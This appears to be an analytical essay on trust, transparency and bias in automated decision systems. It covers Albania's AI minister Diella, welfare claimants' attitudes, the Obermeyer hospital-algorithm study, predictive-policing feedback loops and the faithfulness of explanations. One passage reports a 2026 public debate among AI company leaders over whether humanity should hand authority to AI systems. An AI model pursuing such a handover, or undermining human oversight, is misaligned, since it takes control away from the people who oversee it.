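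*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use information about the quality of AI systems. Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants learned nothing about the systems' quality, some saw each system's accuracy, and one group saw both the accuracy and the quality of each system's data.

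Seeing only a system's accuracy, a figure they could act on, helped people avoid poor systems, and their results improved a lot unless poor systems dominated the pool. The group that saw all the information and faced the pool with the most poor systems also avoided them, but it delegated only about 58 percent of its predictions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. As a result, it earned about 20 percent less than it would have by always delegating. People with full information still did not match their reliance to the quality of the systems.

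The experimenters guaranteed these participants that the figures were true, an advantage no loan applicant has. Erlei and colleagues point out that real providers have an incentive to publish favourable information and hide the rest. The participants could also choose a different system or none, whereas an applicant has to accept whatever system the lender uses.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

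In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier described trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's ill will, or lack of good will, while expecting them not to take advantage of it. Parents, for example, give a babysitter a good deal of discretion, which makes betrayal possible. Baier's test for healthy trust is roughly whether it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. An applicant who trusts a credit bureau to correct its mistakes might stop on learning that the bureau looks only for mistakes that cost lenders money, which publishing the scoring formula would not reveal.

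Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust: Ethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Reliability* (2020), concludes that people can rely on AI but not trust it, because it has no feelings towards the people it affects and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Some theories count any confident prediction of good performance as trust, and AI can meet that standard, but Ryan considers this only reliance. He argues that trust should be placed in the people who develop and use the system, and warns that calling AI itself "trustworthy" may help these developers and users avoid responsibility.

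C. Thi Nguyen gave a contrary account in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), arguing that to trust something is to stop asking whether it will do its job. A climber trusts a rope in this sense, and people trust the ground until an earthquake. They can even feel betrayed by an object, because they had made it part of how they think and act.

Nguyen's account fits the officials who use a decision system better than the people it assesses. An applicant who is refused will ask questions, but a caseworker who has seen a thousand sensible scores may stop opening the files without ever deciding to trust the software. Publishing the model would change little for that caseworker, because trusting the software in Nguyen's sense means not checking it. Ryan's account is more useful for deciding whom to blame when the scores are wrong.

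### A visible mechanism or a justified decision

The philosopher von Eschenbach argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) that trust requires transparency. On this account, trusting someone with a task requires good reason to believe that they are competent and will act on your behalf. Suppose an investor who cares about the climate gives money to a broker, who earns a good return by knowingly buying shares in coal plants. The investor may feel betrayed despite the profit, because how and why the broker acted matters as well as the result. The investor therefore needs some insight into the broker's methods and reasons.

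Like Zerilli and colleagues, von Eschenbach asks for the reasons behind a particular decision rather than a full description of how the software works. Software can produce simplified explanations of complex models, but these may mislead, and many are too technical for the people affected. Those people then have to ask an expert, and von Eschenbach accepts that "our trust is placed in the expert". For example, a patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a technician who understands the explanation. The proper object of trust is this whole network of people, institutions and software.

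This conclusion weakens the claim that trust requires transparency. If the patient can reasonably trust the diagnosis through the doctor, the system has to be transparent to somebody in the network, but not necessarily to the patient. People also trust without any insight, as small children trust their parents. Transparency is more plausibly needed to judge whether somebody deserves trust than to trust them.

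Some philosophers think transparency is the wrong goal because people need to understand why a decision is correct, and seeing the mechanism rarely helps with that. For example, a city might use software to score bids for building a bridge and reject a small firm. The disclosed mechanism might show that the firm lost points for its postcode, because firms from that area have tended to finish late. But a firm's postcode doesn't affect its ability to build a bridge. A justification would give a relevant reason, such as that the job needs ten engineers and the firm has three. The firm could reply that it has just hired seven more.

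On this view, the justification does not have to describe what happened inside the software, because an official reads the case for rejecting the firm and decides whether it is sound. The official's reasons are the ones that count, just as they would be without software. Asking for a justification may also expose bad decisions, since a wrong answer is hard to defend without getting a fact wrong or skipping a step, and an expert might notice the error.

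There is often a reasonable case for either decision. The software might reject one firm with eight engineers because the job needs ten, then accept another with eight because subcontractors can fill the gap. An official who reads either justification alone could fairly agree with it. If all the rejected firms come from one region, only someone who compares many cases will notice. Those who favour justification accept that this is a problem and want regular audits to check that the justifications are consistent. They add that a transparent model would need audits too, because fair and unfair systems alike can use postcodes.

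A justification is more useful than a mechanism to someone contesting a single decision, but less useful to someone investigating corruption. If the software contains a line that gives one company ten extra points, the public should know about it even if that company deserved to win. Both kinds of transparency require audits, so the public still has to trust the auditors.

### Albania's AI minister

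In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become the minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes him as saying it would help make Albania a country where tenders are "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his reasoning that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. He has a point, since software has no bank account and no relatives to favour.

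Diella's actual work has been more modest. It started in January 2025 as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. The Albanian Government counts 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal by September 2025. A month after the appointment, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that it made any real decisions. The government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, and Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". In August 2026 its role in evaluating tenders was still only planned. The government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

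Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, so the president's decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", as DW reports. This is close to Ryan's position, since doubts about Diella are legally doubts about Rama.

The people who built Diella then came under suspicion. They work at the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which also runs e-Albania. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest (*AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, Tirana Times, 2025). The prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders.

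The case covers 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group picked winners in advance, inflated contract values, and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. They also allege that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, IntelliNews reports. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of the seizure.

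Prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and others, but by August 2026 they had not indicted any of them. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. The investigation was still open in September, a year after Diella's appointment, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

None of this is evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but the alleged methods would have worked just as well against software that nobody had tampered with. Suppose a job is worth €3 million, and one group has frightened away every bidder except three companies it controls. They bid €5 million, €5.5 million and €6 million. Software that picks the cheapest valid bid will choose the first, without bias or bribery. The state will overpay by €2 million even though anyone can read the software's code and rerun its decision.

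In Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*, the Albanian political scientist Lutfi Dervishi raised a similar worry, that a corrupt system could supply Diella with manipulated data or filter the data it receives. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, suspects that the software could make corruption easier. Officials who collude with bidders risk being caught, but if nobody can audit the software that picks the winner, someone could change its code or doctor its training data to favour a company and leave no trace. Kayser-Bril has no evidence that this has happened, and auditable decisions would partly address the possibility if the government delivers them.

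Alfapress's summary of *New York Times* reporting includes a more favourable view from a Dr Hoxhaj, who says the government has not interfered in the investigation. If he is right, the prosecutors' conduct is the most reassuring part of the story. They could trace money and question frightened competitors, which nobody can do by reading code.

### What welfare claimants think

Unlike most companies that lose a tender, people who claim benefits often can't afford a lawyer, and they have more to lose from a wrong decision. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from the Toulouse School of Economics and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Human Development asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare decisions. Participants chose between a human administrator with a longer wait, such as eight weeks,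 and a faster AI with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim.

Many people would accept a small loss of accuracy for a quicker answer, but benefit recipients rejected the AI significantly more often than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients had a better understanding of non-recipients' views than the reverse.

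A survey of the general public can hide this difference. In the American sample, about 20 percent of people were receiving benefits. If 60 percent of the others accepted the AI but only 40 percent of recipients did, overall acceptance would be 56 percent. A minister could then truthfully announce that most people supported the system, even though most of the people subject to its decisions opposed it.

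The researchers also told some British participants that claimants could appeal to a human administrator against the AI's decision. This raised trust slightly but barely changed participants' views on using AI. Many said they would prefer a human caseworker even if the AI were equally fast and accurate. The appeal was hypothetical, and people who had won one might feel differently. Still, it is not surprising that the offer reassured few people, since an appeal comes after the money has stopped and the claimant has to do the work.

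People who resented AI in welfare decisions also tended to trust the government less. The resentment could reduce trust, or low trust could cause the resentment. Someone who already expects unfair treatment from the welfare office has little reason to welcome its software, however clearly the office explains it.

Claimants could be wrong about which option would treat them better. Human officials vary widely, as the asylum figures show, and a preference for caseworkers is not evidence that caseworkers are fair. But *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) rejects the idea that mistrust is simply a mistake that better information can correct. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, it describes trust as a moral relationship that institutions build over time. A certificate cannot create that relationship,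 and people who have experienced discrimination or surveillance may have good reason to distrust a system that meets every formal standard. The paper recommends that developers work with the affected communities from the start, and the Max Planck researchers recommend much the same.

### Handing over more than single decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about a much larger transfer of decisions, to AI systems far more capable than people. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe humanity will hand over authority to such systems and in many cases should. The case for this, as Mills presents it, is based on results. Once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for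 people to drive much less. If AI can likewise prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it may be irrational or even unethical.

Mills attributed similar ideas to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

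Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though only some of them welcome it.

Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he drew a comparison with autocracy, arguing that more efficient decisions by a central authority would not justify giving up self-determination. He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He thought the Axios report had confused letting AI govern with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer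 drug.

Amodei wrote that handing over government to AI would be "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He had "mixed" views on automating whole tasks and would accept limits on how independently AI builds the next generation of AI. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

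Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two sides nearly agree about government. Neither settles where a task ends and governing begins. Picking the cheapest valid bid is a task, but before the software can score bids, somebody has to build in answers to political questions, such as whether the state should prefer local firms or pay more for a safer bridge. A welfare system's threshold is a political choice of the same kind. An office that hands over only the scoring may also hand over some of the policy, especially if nobody can say later who set the numbers.

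The comparison with cars also depends on an agreed way to measure failure, which many official decisions lack. Everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and anyone can count crashes, so people could have good reason to rely on a car that no engineer fully understands. Nobody has a comparable count for asylum claims or public priorities, so people would have to judge the system's reasons, which they may be unable to do. Castro reports that in September Altman warned the UN Security Council that AI could come to decide things in ways beyond human understanding or control. In Hardwig's account, a layperson may defer to an expert who has the evidence. But if no human expert can follow the evidence, the layperson has only the system's record, and people who disagree about what counts as success will also disagree about that record.

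## The case that decision systems reproduce and amplify human bias

A model trained on the ratings of a firm's biased managers will usually predict those ratings very well. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, described this problem to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The firm has no unbiased ratings to compare the model with, so the model will score well on standard tests.

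Solon Barocas, a technology researcher, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, argued that such software is only as good as its data. It can pick up the prejudices of earlier decision-makers or patterns of exclusion in society at large. This is usually unintentional, which makes the cause hard to find and to explain to a court. They still wanted employers to use the software carefully, because they thought it could reduce the discrimination people already practise. Their later article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), concludes that fighting prejudice will not be enough and that the law must re-examine what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

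Other critics are more hostile and pay more attention to who gets hurt. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote that "models are opinions embedded in mathematics" (interview in the Los Angeles Times, 2016). She considers models most dangerous when they are secret, harmful and used on a large scale. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) adds that the rich tend to get personal attention, while machines process the poor in bulk. Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* compares automated welfare systems to the county poorhouse, because both hide poverty from the middle class and make inhumane choices easier. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin argues that automation can hide, speed up and deepen discrimination while appearing neutral. She calls this the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated Black Americans.

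All of them accept premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that a system may pick up the biases of the people it learned from. The way the builders use the data determines how much of that bias remains and in which direction.

### Learning from managers' decisions

Suppose two groups of equal size apply for a job, and half the people in each are qualified. The managers accept only qualified applicants, but they accept 80 percent of the qualified applicants in group A and 45 percent of those in group B. Overall, they accept 40 percent of group A and 22.5 percent of group B.

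The firm then trains a model to predict whether a manager would accept an applicant. The model sees each applicant's qualifications and group, so it predicts an 80 percent chance for qualified people in A, 45 percent for qualified people in B and zero for everyone else. What happens next depends on how the firm turns these predictions into decisions:

| Who decides | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
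|---|---|---|
| The managers | 40% | 22.5% |
| A lottery using the predicted chances | 40% | 22.5% |
| The model, accepting anyone above 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The same model, if managers had accepted 60% of qualified people in B | 50% | 50% |

The lottery copies the managers' bias. The 50 percent threshold enlarges it, because qualified people in B had almost an even chance with the managers and have none with the model. But if the managers had been less prejudiced and accepted 60 percent of the qualified people in B, the same threshold would have removed the bias. A threshold of 40 percent would have removed it in the original case too. Real scores are more spread out, so the change in bias would be less abrupt, but a model can still be more or less biased than its data. Measuring its bias requires counting its decisions at the threshold the firm actually uses.

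The damage can also become harder to undo. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites hiring tools used by Amazon and others, and warns that a biased tool's choices become its next training data. In the example, the new records would show nobody accepted from B. A model retrained on them would predict a zero chance for everyone in B, so lowering the threshold to 40 percent would no longer help.

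### Predicting cost instead of illness

A firm can avoid copying its managers' judgments by predicting a later outcome, such as how much an employee sells. But a badly chosen outcome can disadvantage a group even when the records are accurate and the predictions are good. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

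The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sicker patients generally cost more, insurers already record costs, and the care programmes were partly meant to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, which at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the hospital's cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

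The health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and some doctors may treat Black patients differently. Software that correctly predicted the lower spending therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

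The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

No model achieved that figure, which came from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses. A model would have to predict those illnesses. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7 percent in the one that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model's highest-risk group accounted for more of the chronic illness but less of the total cost, 12.1 percent against 16.5 percent for the first. Doctors made most of the final decisions, but they changed the share of Black patients only slightly.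 The patients they enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from picking at random among patients with the same scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

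This is strong evidence for premise 4, but it also counts against premise 3, that people lack an unbiased standpoint from which to judge a system. Researchers and a manufacturer living in the society that produced the bias measured it and removed most of it. Reading the software would have shown them that it predicted cost, but they needed medical records that included race to learn that this harmed Black patients.

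In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, Benjamin praised the study by Obermeyer and colleagues but criticised their explanation that something about Black patients' interactions with the health care system reduces their use of care. She wrote that this wording hides who is responsible, and that Black patients do not "cost less" so much as "they are valued less". She argued that the original tool might have worked similarly for everyone if hospitals valued Black patients equally. Her criticism identifies a limit of the repair, since a new target can give sick Black patients a fairer share of places in one programme but does not close the $1,801 gap in spending.

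Definitions can cause similar problems in other services. A system Los Angeles used to match homeless people with housing counted jail as housing, so time in jail could lower a person's score, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How algorithms worsen inequality*.

### People missing from the records

Even with a sensible target, the records lack outcomes for people the company refused, like CK. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on such records can be biased in the opposite direction from the people who decided whom to accept.

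Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job with identical files. In interviews, managers find that 20 people in each group are outstanding, 40 are good and 40 are weak. If hired, 18 of the outstanding people, 24 of the good ones and 8 of the weak ones would succeed, so half of each group would. The managers hire everyone outstanding or good from A, but only the outstanding people from B. Of their 60 hires from A, 42 succeed, or 70 percent. Of their 20 hires from B, 18 succeed, or 90 percent. A model trained on these results, with access to the files and groups but not the interviews, will predict that applicants from B are more likely to succeed and rank them higher.

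Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". It occurs only when managers hold B to a higher standard out of prejudice, some information never reaches the file, and outcomes are known only for the people hired. If the same managers also rate B's work unfairly, B's apparent advantage may disappear. The reversed model is also inaccurate, because it favors B when the two groups are equally good, and it overestimates both.

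Employers may profit more from a model that reproduces past prejudice than from one that helps the disadvantaged group. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares models that predict past managers' decisions, which pass on the managers' prejudice, with models that predict how accepted applicants turn out, which reverse it. In its mathematical analysis, firms do better with the model that reverses prejudice only when the past decisions were mildly prejudiced. When those decisions were very prejudiced, firms eventually do better on average with the model that passes the prejudice on, so competition may fail to correct bias where it is worst.

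Missing data on outcomes also protects a system from criticism. O'Neil describes Sarah Wysocki, a Washington teacher whose principal and pupils' parents rated her highly. The district dismissed her and 205 other teachers for low evaluation scores. Half of Wysocki's score came from a model of her pupils' progress in tests. She suspected that teachers at her pupils' previous school had inflated their earlier results by correcting their exam answers, which would have made the children seem to fall behind in her class. The district found the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. After dismissing the teachers, it had no way to learn how many of them had been good.

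The data used by a decision system sometimes leaves out whole sections of society. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Eubanks (2018) objects that the model draws on records of families who use public services and has none on families who pay for private help. A county official, Erin Dalton, told her, "We definitely oversample the poor", but thought the data could still help protect children. The county had published the model's variables but refused to release their weights. Publishing the weights would have shown families what raised their scores, but the data would still have lacked the wealthier families.

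### Patrols and recorded crime

Some systems influence the data they later learn from. Police departments use software to choose where to patrol based on past crime records, and officers then record crimes where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the consequences with a simple model in which one officer patrols either district A or district B each day. The chance of going to A equals A's share of all recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime, that district's count rises by one.

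Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of days in either district, and each starts with one recorded crime. If the next recorded crime happens to be in A, the count is 2 to 1, and A now gets two-thirds of the patrols on average. If the one after that is in A as well, its share rises to three-quarters. Writing *a* and *b* for the two counts, the chance that the next recorded crime is in A is

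0.10*a* / (0.10*a* + 0.10*b*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The crime rate cancels out, so new records repeat the existing split and don't show which district has more crime. The patrols eventually settle at a split that depends on chance and on the starting counts. If each district starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely, including 90 to 10. If past policing has left A with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40, A will usually end up with between 50 and 70 percent of the patrols, even though the districts are equally safe. On average the split stays at 60 to 40, so when crime is equal, the loop preserves an old bias more than it enlarges it.

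It does enlarge differences in crime. If the officer finds crimes on 10 percent of days in A and 11 percent in B, patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4 percent. Instead, B's share keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol. This can take a very long time. The counts of recorded crimes grow like savings accounts that pay 10 and 11 percent interest, so B's count would have to grow about 2,000-fold before A's share of patrols fell from a half to a third. Larger differences in crime speed this up, and so does discarding old records, as the commercial system PredPol does. In a simulation with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and gradual loss of old records, one district ended up with all the patrols, although its share in proportion to drug use would have been 56.7 percent.

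Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, because they enter the records even when no officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for this case. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, B's share in the example settles at 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4, and the Oakland district's share settles at about 60 percent. The loop is therefore a much smaller risk for a police force that relies mainly on emergency calls than for one that looks for drug offences, which residents may seldom report.

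The researchers correct for this by discarding records in proportion to patrols. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B and finds a crime on 10 percent of days in each, for a total of 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software then ignores 90 percent of the crimes from A and 10 percent of those from B, which leaves nine from each and matches the equal crime rates. When the researchers applied the correction to PredPol's inputs in a simulation, its predictions fluctuated widely around the right ratio.

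The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people in A on each patrol, they will find more crime there, and adjusting for the number of patrols will not remove the difference. Residents may also report crime less readily in one district than in the other. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail in such cases.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but it could subside for a while when crime shifted between neighbourhoods. PredPol was generally the fairest and most accurate, but its bias usually grew faster than the others', so a short trial might make it look better than it would be later. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds more generally that feedback can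 preserve, strengthen or reduce a model's bias.

Feedback can change people's lives as well as the records. O'Neil describes employers who reject applicants with poor credit scores. Without a job, an applicant falls behind on bills, and the score drops further. Discarding records would not help here, because the missed payments are real. The lender's prediction that the applicant would miss payments comes true partly because employers acted on the credit score.

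### Removing race or sex

The simplest proposal is to leave race, sex and similar facts out of a model. In the hiring example, this works perfectly if nothing else in the files reveals an applicant's group. Because managers accepted 62.5 percent of qualified people, the model then predicts a 62.5 percent chance of acceptance for every qualified applicant, and with a threshold of 50 percent it accepts them all.

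But suppose the files include postcodes, and 90 percent of group B live in the north of the city while 90 percent of group A live in the south. Managers accepted 48.5 percent of the qualified northerners and 76.5 percent of the qualified southerners. Because the northern figure is below half, the model rejects everyone in the north. It accepts 45 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B, a much wider gap than the managers' own, even though the files don't record anyone's group. If only 80 percent of each group lived in its own part of the city, the figure for northerners would be 52 percent and the model would accept every qualified person. So deleting the group can work if the remaining facts are poor clues to it. An investigator can check this by training a second model to predict the group from all those facts together, since several weak clues may identify the group when combined.

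Deleting the clues as well may mean losing useful information. Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit. The distance between home and work was one of its best predictors, but Evolv decided not to use it because people of different races often live in different neighbourhoods. Other companies did use it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious rule for how closely a fact must track race before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify its use. They also doubt that US law handles such cases well, since a court may accept a factor that predicts job performance.

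Prince and Schwarcz (2023) propose a narrower test of what they call proxy discrimination. They ask whether a fact is useful to the company at least partly because it separates a protected group from others. Distance from work is a proxy in this sense if it helps predict quitting because it reveals race, and race is correlated with quitting for some other reason, but not if it predicts quitting only because long commutes exhaust people. A company can discriminate in this way unwittingly, since it may know only that the model works.

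The hospitals' software already excluded race, so deleting it would not have helped. Even so, the US housing department once proposed to shield housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected traits nor close proxies for them. Xiang (2022) warns that the law could permit biased algorithms while treating attempts to correct them as illegal discrimination.

Measuring unequal outcomes requires knowing or estimating people's race or sex. Whether the model should also use that information depends largely on what it predicts. If a hospital predicts illness, using race can reduce bias. A Black patient who cost $5,000 last year was probably sicker than a White patient who cost the same, so a model that ignores race will tend to underestimate the Black patient's needs. If the hospital predicts cost, using race can increase bias, because the model can then predict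 even lower spending on equally sick Black patients. In the hiring example, too, using group membership harmed B because the model was predicting the managers' prejudiced decisions.

Access to protected traits can also help a model when the same fact means different things in different groups. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm whose few older employees succeed with different credentials from its many younger ones. A model trained on all of them will mostly learn to favour the younger employees' credentials. If it can use age, it may learn to recognise good applicants of both kinds, provided the firm has employed enough older people to learn from.

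Cofone proposes changing the training data instead of blocking or allowing protected traits. In the hiring example, the firm could relabel some of the rejected people in group B as accepted, until the records showed the managers accepting 80 percent of the qualified people in each group. The model would then accept everyone qualified without needing to know anyone's group. But to decide how many rejections to relabel, a real firm would need to estimate how many of the rejected people were qualified. It couldn't get that estimate from the managers' records, which show only whom the managers accepted.

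## Whether the reasons a system gives are its real reasons

A firm that has repaired its training data still has to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down. Suppose the letter blames a lack of experience. The explanation is faithful if lack of experience really produced the decision. Someone with access to the system can check this by adding five years of experience to the file, changing nothing else, and running it again. They can also leave the experience alone and change the applicant's name. Either change has four possible results:

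| | The stated reasons cite the factor | The stated reasons omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the decision | The explanation passes | A real reason is missing |
| Changing it makes no difference | The reason may be invented | No sign of a problem |

An applicant rejected for lacking both experience and a required licence would still be rejected if the experience were added, even though both reasons are true. So when a stated reason is tested by changing it, a changed decision is better evidence than an unchanged one. How well an explanation does in this test depends largely on whether it comes from a readable model, a calculation made after the decision, or an LLM's own account.

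### Models simple enough to read

With a readable model, the reasons come straight from the rule that makes the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models when the stakes are high. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only these people:

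- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had about the same true and false positive rates as COMPAS.

Anyone can see what these rules respond to by reading them. They predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, so "because he is a young man" is a faithful explanation. Because the rule is visible, a defence lawyer can object that it penalises the man for his sex. A judge who uses COMPAS, by contrast, may not even know that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. The length of the COMPAS form also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong on a 130-entry form, about 73 percent of the forms will contain an error.

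Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in meaningful columns such as age and number of defaults. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by interpreting its results and correcting the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes a case in credit scoring, where an analyst named Hoadley found that readable models outperformed black boxes, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot. Many models often fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

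Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring sellers to report how accurate a readable model would be. The case is weaker for applications written in prose, because the prose first has to be converted into columns of data. If an LLM does that by rating each applicant's communication skills from one to five, people can read the final rule but not the reasons for the rating.

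### Explanations computed afterwards

Companies that keep a complex model can add a simpler one to explain it. Rudin points out that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, since if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. Two models can also reach the same result in different ways. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the journalists' model wrongly identified race itself as a factor in COMPAS's results.

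Another popular approach divides the credit for a score among the inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP, a widely used method of this kind, can do no better than guessing at what would happen if an input changed. Suppose a lender's score adds points for income to points for other things. An applicant who earns €40,000 gets 60 points for income and the average applicant gets 50, so SHAP credits income with +10. As long as the average stays at 50, SHAP reports +10 whether an income of €42,000 would get 65 points or 55. An applicant who takes "+10" to mean that a higher income would raise the score may therefore be mistaken.

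The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed for flexible models such as neural networks. SHAP may give the right impression of a particular model, but its output alone cannot show that it has. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with changed inputs instead. This favours the kind of explanation the EU Court of Justice suggested in CK's case, which tells applicants how different data would have changed the result. Anyone with access to the system can check such an explanation by running the system with that data.

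### The bouncer problem

CK had no such access. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares people in this position to someone turned away from a club by a bouncer. If the bouncer blames their white shoes, they can see that their shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer lets in other people with white shoes.

A single explanation can never show whether the stated reason for a decision was the real one. For every yes-or-no rule that uses only permitted facts, another such rule gives the opposite answer in every case, so exactly half of these rules lead to a refusal for any one applicant. Whatever its real reason for refusing someone, a dishonest provider can therefore present one of these lawful rules as its own.

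Comparing many decisions helps expose false reasons. If the bouncer turns away one person in white shoes and admits another who matches the first in every respect the bouncer may consider, the decision must have depended on something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, and they prove that any fixed system that relies on a forbidden fact produces at least one.

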